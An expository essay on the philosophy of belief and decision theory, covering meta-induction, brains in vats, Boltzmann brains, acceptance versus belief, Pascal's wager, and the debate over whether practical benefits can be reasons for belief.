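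The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a more recent version of Reichenbach's strategy. His forecaster combines the predictions of all the methods available to her, giving more weight to those that have done better than her own combination. If there are finitely many methods, she will provably do as well as the best of them in the long run, and there is a bound on how far behind she can fall in the meantime. Schurz argues that we should favour ordinary induction because it has the best record so far. Tom Sterkenburg replies that this justifies relying on induction for the next prediction at most, and only if its record is so good that it dominates the combination. The guarantee is also only relative to the available methods, so if all of them are about to fail, the forecaster will fail too.

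### When a hypothesis makes no difference to action

A *brain in a vat* is an imaginary brain that scientists keep alive in a tank and supply with experiences like ours. Adlam thinks that any of us might be one, but has no idea how likely this is and wouldn't know how to respond if it were true. Adlam hardly ever acts on the possibility, so someone who inferred Adlam's beliefs from these choices would wrongly think that Adlam has a low credence in it. Adlam concludes that for hypotheses of this kind, including Everett's branching universe, belief has no systematic link to rational behaviour.

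The expected utility formula shows how this can happen. Let v be a woman's credence that she is a brain in a vat, and suppose that nothing she does would matter if she were, so that every act would then have the same utility, k. For any act A,

EU(A) = (1 − v) × EU(A if she is not in a vat) + v × k

The same act comes out best for any v below 1, so she will make the same choices whether v is 0.01 or 0.99. The problem is worse under Savage's theorem, which gives a credence of 0 to any state whose outcomes never affect the agent's preferences.

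The woman with the taxi fares also had preferences that didn't reveal her credence, but we could ask her how likely she thought rain was. Adlam has no number to report if we ask about the vat.

However, some choices would still depend on v. A brain in a vat can still enjoy a good dinner, but buying medicine for strangers helps nobody if the strangers don't exist. Suppose the dinner is worth 10 units to the woman either way, and the medicine is worth 15 if the strangers are real. She should choose the medicine only if v is below 1/3. If she regularly makes such sacrifices, that is some evidence that she thinks the vat unlikely. Adlam can answer that it may equally be evidence that she never considers the vat when she makes decisions.

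Adlam also argues that the problem spreads to ordinary beliefs. We usually give heads and tails a credence of 0.5 each. But if we are brains in vats, there is no coin, so the two credences should add up to 1 minus our credence that we are brains in vats. If we can't assign a number to that credence, we can't assign one to our credence in heads either.

This is less damaging than it seems. If v, the probability that you are in a vat, is 0.1, heads and tails should get 0.45 each, and an even bet is still fair because you have no real money to lose in the vat. Your betting odds measure your credence in heads *given* that there is a coin, which can be 0.5 even if you have no idea what v is. The gap appears only if you ask how likely heads is without assuming that there is a coin.

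Adlam's last point is more radical. People usually choose between acts by considering what experiences are likely to follow. If a hypothesis gives them no way to do this, they may reasonably have no preferences about what to do if it is true. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to people who lack these preferences.

### Does undermining our evidence make a hypothesis false?

Nobody has evidence of brains in vats, but some theories in cosmology predict something similar. A *Boltzmann brain* is a short-lived brain, complete with false memories, that forms when particles happen to come together in the right way. It is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, though Norton (2022) argues in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain* that the idea lacks the physical foundation of Boltzmann's own arguments. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating at random, there will be far more of these brains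 than ordinary observers.

Suppose a well-supported theory implies that, across all of time, 1,000 observers have experiences exactly like yours, and that 999 of them are Boltzmann brains. If you think you are equally likely to be any of them, you should be 99.9 percent confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. But if you are one, your memories of physics are random, and you have no reason to believe the theory.

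You can't find out whether you are a chance fluctuation by waiting to see whether the world around you vanishes. Carroll (2017) points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that in a universe dominated by such fluctuations, most observers who remember waiting and seeing nothing change are fluctuations too. He calls the theory that we live in such a universe "cognitively unstable", because nobody can accept it and also think they have good reason to. He recommends giving such theories a prior credence of zero, or very nearly zero, "if only on pragmatic grounds". McQueen and Müller (2026) explain in *Realism about the external world* that physicists could then reject cosmological models that fit all their observations.

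But instability seems to be a reason to stop relying on an argument, not a reason to think its conclusion false. If you learn that a clock displays random times, its reading of 8:17 gives you no reason to believe that it is 8:17, but no evidence that it isn't either. Carroll's recommendation can also have strange consequences. A universe could avoid being full of Boltzmann brains if, before many formed, empty space decayed into a different state, destroying all life. There are other ways to avoid them, but it would be odd to become more confident of this one just because science would otherwise be hard to trust.

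Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, thinks that ordinary conditionalization is enough to reject these theories. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, explains how this could work. Randomly formed brains would have a much wider range of experiences than people do, most of them presumably gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary person in a small universe has a one in a million chance of having experiences like yours, and a Boltzmann brain has a one in a trillion chance. Your experiences then favour the small universe by a factor of a million, even though they include reading that the universe is large. This gives you evidence against the brains, not merely a reason to ignore them. But the argument depends on a disputed way of treating self-locating beliefs, and a rule that favoured universes with more observers could cancel the effect.

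Elga also argues that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow a pill and then read on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. If you were certain beforehand that you would see those words only if you had taken the drug, you should conclude that you have taken it. You don't need to trust your eyesight, because the conclusion depends only on how likely the experience was under each hypothesis. If the drug instead made people see random strings of letters, a readable label would be strong evidence that you hadn't taken it, and that something else was wrong.

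So evidence can support or count against a hypothesis on which that evidence is unreliable. But conditionalization needs prior credences, and Adlam has none for the hypothesis that we are brains in vats. The evidence doesn't help either, because scientists who wanted to imitate an ordinary life would produce exactly the same experiences.

In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard argues that being wrong about the science, through deception, delusion or something else, is a more serious worry than being a Boltzmann brain. It can't be rational to be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, since your only grounds are what human scientists seem to have reported, and a Boltzmann brain would know nothing about human scientists. But if the science seems to support a conclusion that undermines the science itself, you have some reason to suspect that you are wrong about the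 science.

### Accepting without believing

Several philosophers have distinguished belief from *acceptance*. L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial while believing that he is guilty. In Cohen's view, we can choose what to accept but not what to believe.

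Michael Bratman emphasized that acceptance varies with the situation. You may be equally confident that a chair and a ladder are sound, but you might still sit on the chair without checking it and check the ladder before you climb it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. Van Fraassen applied a similar distinction between acceptance and belief to science, arguing that someone can accept a theory and work within it while believing only that it is right about what we can observe.

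This distinction fits Reichenbach's argument. His table supports using the regularity of nature as a premise, but he never claimed that it supports believing that nature is regular. The distinction also explains how Adlam can ignore the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis without thinking it unlikely. Carroll's physicists could decline to work on theories that predict many Boltzmann brains without becoming any more confident that empty space will decay.

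But we usually need credences to decide what to accept. If you thought the chair had an even chance of collapsing, you would check the chair too. The regularity of nature is an exception only because, in Reichenbach's table, we could do no better by relying on another premise. When relying on an assumption has a downside, as it does for the fisherman, we have to ask how likely the assumption is to be true.

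Acceptance is also hard to confine to a single premise. If we accept that nature is regular without believing it, it seems we can only accept, not believe, that the sun will rise tomorrow. Reichenbach agreed, and called the whole system of knowledge a "blind posit". Hardly anyone can live like this, and he was content for people to keep believing in induction, partly because many wouldn't act on it otherwise. Crispin Wright argues instead that we are entitled to hold a few basic principles, including that nature is regular, without argument. Salmon thought that relying on postulates nobody can justify would make scientific method a matter of faith.

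A less drastic option is to treat ordinary credences as conditional. The companion can have a credence of 0.5 in heads, given that there is a coin and it will keep behaving as it has. On the same condition, he can say that the gambler's 0.7 is too high and predict how much it will cost her. He doesn't need a credence in the condition itself, because he would have no better way to bet if it were false.

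A cosmologist can't stop there, because she wants to find out whether the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. She may accept that her memories are reliable so that she can do physics at all, but that gives her no additional reason to believe they are.

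## Is deciding what to believe different from deciding what to do?

Reichenbach called an inductive conclusion a wager, but he only needed people to act on it. In the most famous wager in philosophy, the prize goes to those who believe. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued, in notes that appeared in 1670, that someone who doubts whether God exists should believe it anyway, because of what she stands to gain:

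| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite happiness (∞) | A small loss (−1) |
| Don't believe | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |

If p is her credence that God exists, the expected utility of believing is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (−1) = ∞

for any p above 0, however small. The expected utility of not believing is 0.

The infinite prize causes two problems. If there might be a god who rewards only doubters, both rows contain an infinite prize. Alan Hájek also points out that she could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so by Pascal's reasoning this plan is as good as trying at once. A large finite prize avoids the coin problem. If the prize is worth a million units, she should believe if p is above about one in a million, and tossing a coin halves her expected gain.

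With either prize, the argument takes p as given, so if she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that God exists, the table gives her no reason to raise that estimate. Pascal knew that doubters can't usually believe something just because believing it would benefit them, so he advised them to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe.

The same puzzle arises with smaller prizes. Suppose the millionaire who rewarded incoherent credences now offers the gambler's companion $1,000 to become 70 percent confident of heads after three tails. That confidence would cost him an average of 2 cents a toss at the machine that sells tickets at random prices, so the prize would cover his losses for 50,000 tosses. If a pill would change his mind, he has a good reason to take it, but it is much less clear that he has a reason to think heads is 70 percent likely.

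Emily's bribe in the garden offered her accuracy, but this one offers money. The money is a *practical reason for belief*, meaning that it benefits whoever holds the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Evidentialists* deny that such benefits are reasons to believe anything. *Pragmatists* think they are, and some think there are no other reasons for belief.

### Whether to believe it and whether it is true

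In 2005 the philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman argued that deciding what to believe is sharply different from deciding what to do. If you ask whether to believe that it will rain tomorrow, you will find yourself asking whether it *will* rain, and answering that question settles what to believe. Shah and Velleman call this feature of belief *transparency*. Action is different, because you can be sure that it will rain and still wonder whether to carry an umbrella. They explain transparency by what the word "belief" means. To think of a state as a belief is to think that it is correct only if it is true, so anyone deciding what to believe has already accepted truth as the standard.

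Pamela Hieronymi makes a similar distinction by asking which question a reason bears on. A forecast bears on whether it will rain, and in settling that question you come to believe that it will. The $1,000 bears on whether it would be good to have a certain belief, and you can answer yes without having the belief. On this view, the companion has a reason to take the pill, which is an act, but no reason to hold the belief the pill produces.

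Shah went on to argue that only evidence can be a reason to believe. He added the assumption that a reason for doing something must be able to serve as a premise when you deliberate about whether to do it. If transparency is right, only evidence can serve as a premise when you deliberate about whether to believe something.

In *No Exception for Belief*, Rinard (2017) is willing to grant the added premise but not transparency. She imagines that for your birthday you get a book about what makes people happy and a machine with three buttons. The first button takes you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, the second plays a favourite album, and the third instantly makes you believe in an afterlife, despite your strong evidence against it. You might know that there is no afterlife and still ask whether you should believe in one, since believing would improve your holiday. Anyone who assumes that the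 facts about the afterlife must settle this question is already assuming that pragmatists are wrong.

A separatist can say that you are only deciding which button to press. Rinard answers that we don't normally call only the button press rational. If music would improve your holiday, it is rational for you to be listening to it, not just to press "play".

It is hard to reason from the benefits of a belief to the belief itself. Sinhababu, in *Rational epistemic akrasia for the ambivalent pragmatist*, describes Nevia, a pragmatist who knows that she would stop being lonely if she believed that her imaginary friend Alexius existed. She concludes that she should believe it, but this doesn't imply that Alexius exists, so she still thinks that he doesn't. An evidentialist who concludes that she should believe something has also concluded that it is probably true, so she can believe it. Even if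 pragmatists are right about what Nevia should believe, she would need a pill or a machine to make her believe it.

Rinard considers this an accident of human psychology that doesn't hold for everyone. Some religious people say that they believe because their faith gives their lives meaning. The philosopher Roger White reports that as a small child he decided there were no monsters under his bed because life would be easier that way. In principle, a creature could will itself to believe something and sincerely believe it a moment later, while admitting that its method had nothing to do with the truth.

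Perhaps it could, but the belief would be hard to keep. If the companion remembers taking the pill and remembers knowing that the coin was fair, he has excellent evidence that his new credence is wrong. To earn his $1,000 for long, he would have to forget or ignore this evidence.

### One standard for everything

Rinard's view, which she calls *Equal Treatment*, is that we should judge whether a belief is rational in exactly the same way we judge whether it is rational to wear a raincoat or mow the lawn. If it is rational to wear a raincoat when no alternative has a higher expected value, then it is also rational to believe in an afterlife when no alternative has a higher expected value. The view doesn't require people to believe what they can't, just as it doesn't require a deaf person to listen to music.

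Equal Treatment can explain why truth usually matters. People need true beliefs to get to a talk on time, feed their children well or avoid buying a house with bad foundations, and evidence is the best guide to what is true. Rinard compares someone who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in tune. Singing in tune is nearly always the right thing to do, but not if a tyrant will torture the singer for it.

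She also thinks we already make exceptions in practice. It can seem rational for a patient to believe that she will recover from a dangerous illness if the evidence is evenly balanced and optimism improves her chances. This is a weaker example than the button, because the patient's confidence makes her belief more likely to be true, as Bob's did at the chasm. When the evidence is one-sided, following it tends to seem rational even if the resulting belief does harm. Kelly considers an athlete who has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly and believes it, which predictably makes her do worse. Her belief still seems rational, and "her rationality would seem to be part of her problem".

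Rinard's *Equal Treatment for Belief* opposes the view that you should sometimes *try* to believe something that you should not believe. *Problems with purely pragmatic belief* (Avni 2021) discusses Rinard's counterexample. Hundreds of miners are trapped in each of two mines, and a billionaire will rescue those in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even. Neither captain has any evidence about this. Captain Merriweather tries to believe it and succeeds, so his miners live. Captain Bellwether tries and fails, so his miners die. On the view Rinard opposes, Bellwether did everything he should, because he tried to believe and didn't, while Merriweather did one thing he shouldn't have by believing. Rinard thinks this is backwards and that Merriweather is the hero.

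Avni replies by changing the case a little at a time. Suppose each captain could only ask the billionaire to toss a coin, and Merriweather's coin landed heads. Neither captain would deserve more praise than the other. The same would be true if each instead had a pill with a 50 percent chance of producing the belief. If both captains in the original case try equally hard by equally unreliable methods, Merriweather is merely lucky there too.

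This is convincing about praise, but a pragmatist can accept it. People often fail to do what they should through no fault of their own, like a driver who should be at the hospital by noon but gets stuck behind an accident. Bellwether may be blameless even if he should have had the belief.

Avni also argues that Equal Treatment leads to contradictory advice. Suppose the billionaire will rescue the miners if a captain believes that the number of stars is even *and* believes nothing that he should believe according to Equal Treatment. So much is at stake that the captain should meet both conditions. He should therefore believe that the number is even. But then he should believe it according to Equal Treatment, so by the second condition he shouldn't believe it.

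However, a billionaire could set the same trap for acts by offering to rescue the miners if the captain raised his hand and did nothing that he should do according to the correct theory of action. Separatists need a theory of action too, so they can't avoid such traps by treating belief differently. Avni suggests that contradictory advice about belief is worse than contradictory advice about action, but this is a much smaller advantage for separatists.

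Equal Treatment has simplicity in its favour, since evidentialists seem to need one rule for beliefs and another for everything else. Singh, in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*, denies that they do. This is plausible, because other states of mind are also hard to adopt for a reward. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will be paid before you have to drink, so you will have no reason to drink by then, and if you know this now, it is hard to form the intention. Similarly, a large reward for being afraid of a kitten doesn't make the kitten frightening.

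One could therefore have a single rule that a state of mind is reasonable if it fits its object. Under this rule, fear is reasonable if the object is dangerous, and belief is reasonable if the evidence supports it. Rinard would apply Equal Treatment to emotions too, and say that people should avoid even justified anger if it would only do harm. But if both sides can offer a uniform theory, simplicity is no reason to prefer either one.

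### Can evidence and money go on the same scale?

*Pluralists* accept both kinds of reason. Some think "rational" has two senses, so the companion's belief after taking the pill is practically rational but epistemically irrational. Rinard objects that rationality would then be a poor guide. Whether or not the companion has the belief, he is irrational in one sense, and he has no way to tell which sense matters more.

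Other pluralists hope to weigh the two kinds of reason and reach one overall verdict. In *Against the newer evidentialists*, Thorstad mentions a proposal by Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper that the rationality of both beliefs and acts depends on how important our aims are and how likely we are to achieve them. On this proposal, evidence settles only the likelihood. The aim of having an accurate belief competes with the aim of getting money, but evidence never competes directly with money.

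If the companion moved his credence to 0.7, he would gain $1,000, but his expected Brier score would rise from 0.50 to 0.58, a loss of 0.08 points of accuracy. To compare the gain with the loss, he needs to know how much money a point of accuracy is worth to him, which he can't work out from facts about the coin. He should move if a point is worth less than $12,500 to him and stay if it is worth more.

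Berker doubts that the two kinds of reason can combine in any sensible way, because they have different effects when they are evenly balanced. If two jobs are equally good, you may take either, but if the evidence for and against rain is equally strong, you should suspend judgement. A small bonus would make one job the better choice, but it would be strange if a dollar could make it rational to be sure of rain when the evidence was balanced.

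### Where do the credences come from?

Every calculation so far has used somebody's credences. Pascal's table requires a credence that God exists, and the companion has to estimate how likely the pill is to work and how likely the millionaire is to pay. David Christensen argues that this reliance on credences is a serious problem for anyone who thinks practical rationality is the only kind.

Thorstad sets out the options that Christensen considers. On one, a belief is rational if holding it has the best expected consequences, given what the person already believes. Suppose Charlie always finds soap disgusting but is sure that it will taste great from now on. Given that belief, he can expect good consequences from believing that today's bar will taste great, because he will then eat it. His belief about today's bar would therefore be rational, which is hard to accept.

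One could instead calculate the consequences from what it would be *rational* for Charlie to believe. This gives the right answer about him but makes the theory circular. Skipper considers whether we could avoid the circularity by taking one claim at a time. But to find the rational credence in a claim, we would need rational credences about what would happen if Charlie held a given credence in it. To find those, we would need rational credences about what would happen if he held them, and so on without end.

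Rinard accepts the circle but points out that the rule still excludes some combinations of beliefs. For example, you can't rationally believe a claim while believing that you would do better not to believe it. Christensen says this leaves only a thin notion of rational belief.

The gambler's case shows how little the test requires. At the machine with random prices, she expects to make 24.5 cents a toss with her credence of 0.7, but only 22.5 cents with a credence of 0.5. Her companion also expects to do best with his own credence, so both pass.

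Christensen's third option is to calculate the consequences from what the evidence supports. Charlie's evidence is that soap tastes awful, so he should neither believe that he will enjoy it nor eat it. Christensen argues that this brings in a standard for beliefs that has nothing to do with their benefits, and that we need this standard to judge *acts* as well. If so, even someone who cares only about what people do needs it.

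Several philosophers accept this option but deny that it requires a separate kind of rationality. Skipper proposes basing both rational belief and rational action on *evidential probability*, which is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. He treats this as a fact about the evidence, not a rule about what anyone should think. Thorstad agrees that pragmatists may use evidence and may even call evidential support a standard of a kind. Humility and coherence are standards too, but we don't conclude that each has its own kind of rationality.

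This version of pragmatism has an odd result when the prize is large enough. The companion's evidence supports taking the pill, so he should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. But what he should do also depends on his evidence, which still supports 0.5, so he should turn down a ticket that costs 60 cents. It would then be rational for him to have the credence but not to act on it. A separatist would say more simply that he had a good reason to take the pill and no reason to think that heads was likely.

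The gambler and her companion disagree about how likely heads is. Expected utility can't settle that disagreement, because each of them has to assign a probability to heads before calculating it. Whether we call the standard for such beliefs "rationality" matters less than this.

### Evidence about things nobody cares about

One might still try to explain this standard by its usefulness. On what Kelly calls the instrumentalist conception, epistemic rationality is just the ordinary rationality of taking means to one's ends, applied to cognitive ends such as having true beliefs. The teaching handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) gives his definitions.

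Kelly argues that evidence can give people a reason to believe something even when believing it serves none of their goals. I may not care whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if I come across strong evidence that he was, I have a reason to believe it. If you tell me the ending of a film I plan to see tonight, I have good reason to believe you, even though I didn't want to know. If evidence gave people reasons only by serving their goals, it would give me none in these cases.

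Instrumentalists can reply that everyone has a general goal of believing truths, but this seems false, since most people are content to be ignorant about most things. They can also appeal to a community's goals instead of each member's. Other people may rely on what I tell them about Russell, even if I don't care. This second reply works less well for the film if I am going alone and will never discuss it.

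Rinard can answer more bluntly that evidence gives us no reason to believe anything unless believing it serves some purpose. This has some plausibility, since nobody would criticize you for having no opinion on whether your desk has an even number of dust specks on it, even if you had good evidence about it. But Kelly's examples also support a weaker claim, that if you do have an opinion, the evidence limits which ones are reasonable. If I respond to your spoiler by becoming confident that the film ends some other way, I have made a mistake, even though I may enjoy my evening more as a result. It is hard to explain that mistake by any goal of mine.

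### What is a true belief worth?

Another way to apply decision theory to belief is to count accuracy as a good alongside money. Adlam argues that this creates a new problem, because even if we knew exactly how an agent valued money and accuracy separately, we could not infer her credences from her behaviour without also knowing how much weight she gave to each.

Suppose a woman would pay up to 48 cents, out of pure curiosity, to find out whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday. If her credence in rain is c, she expects a Brier score of 2c(1 − c) now and 0 once she knows. The most she would pay is what that improvement is worth to her. Her 48-cent limit is therefore consistent with a credence of 0.4 or 0.6 if she values a one-point improvement at $1, and with 0.2 or 0.8 if she values it at $1.50.

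In this case we could find out more by offering her a bet. If she is going to learn the answer tonight anyway, betting on rain won't affect her accuracy, so the most she will pay for the bet shows her credence in rain. We could then work out what a point of accuracy is worth to her. This is like Ramsey's method of holding one thing steady while measuring another.

But it would help with her other choices only if accuracy always had the same weight, and Adlam doubts that it does. If truth were always as important as our practical goals, rationality would require us to look for truths, and someone who sat around instead of doing experiments would be irrational, not just lazy. So the proper weight must vary, and choosing it in each case is itself a decision. We could introduce "super-utilities" to compare different weightings, but these would be so abstract that no behaviour could reveal them.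 Or we could admit that some decisions fall outside decision theory. Adlam suggests that deciding what to believe may then be one of them.

But people also trade money against health, sleep and the company of friends, and how much each matters varies from day to day. Decision theorists don't usually say that an agent must first decide how to weight these goods, because her utilities for complete outcomes already include the trade-offs. If a point of accuracy about Lisbon is worth $1 to her and a point about dust is worth nothing, her utilities can include that too, without any super-utilities.

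However, if accuracy is one good among many, enough of some other good will always outweigh it. The companion should then give up his opinion about the coin if he is offered enough money, which returns us to Equal Treatment. Adlam's argument is therefore strongest against someone who wants decision theory both to cover belief and to tell us which beliefs the evidence supports, since a single scale that includes money won't do the second.

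### Scoring beliefs by accuracy alone

Greaves and Wallace avoided this problem in their argument for conditionalization by considering only decisions about what to believe and leaving money out of them. Adlam objects that practical interests always affect real decisions of this kind. People consider time, money and comfort when they choose which questions to think about, when to stop gathering evidence and whom to ask.

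One can reply that most of these are decisions about what to *do*. A doctor may reasonably skip a painful biopsy, or stop reading about an illness because she is tired. But once she has a test result, her tiredness doesn't affect how likely it is that the patient is ill. If we separate inquiry from belief in this way, practical interests can affect which evidence she has without affecting what it supports.

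It is then natural to judge a belief by its accuracy alone, just as a judge at a singing contest can ignore how much the singers need the prize money. The only difficulty is that decision theory doesn't supply this restriction. Its rules apply to whatever an agent values, and someone who values money more than accuracy breaks none of them by taking the pill. To leave out how much she values money, we must already think, as separatists do, that money is the wrong kind of thing to count when the question is what to believe.

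Separating belief from action is also useful to people who care about consequences. Rinard suggests that the harm done by racial profiling can be a reason not to believe that crime rates differ between races, even if the evidence indicates that they do. Avni imagines a police officer who reads an accurate report of such a difference. If she refuses to believe it, she has no reason to look for an explanation, but if she believes it and still refuses to profile anyone, she can investigate. She might discover that some members of one race break into grocery shops at night, take food and leave the right money because the shops won't serve them. She can then campaign against the discrimination. A pragmatist could count this as a benefit of believing the report, but the officer couldn't have foreseen it when deciding whether to believe.

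But if the companion's $1,000 is no reason to think that heads is 70 percent likely, then by the same rule the 2 cents a toss that the gambler loses is no reason to think that it is 50 percent likely. The same goes for the 20 cents that the man with the two weather tickets loses, unless the loss reveals a fault in his beliefs.

The gambler can still learn from her results. She expects to make 24.5 cents a toss from the machine but makes 10.5. After a few hundred tosses, the shortfall is strong evidence that the coin doesn't behave as she thinks, and it would be equally strong if she were playing with somebody else's money.
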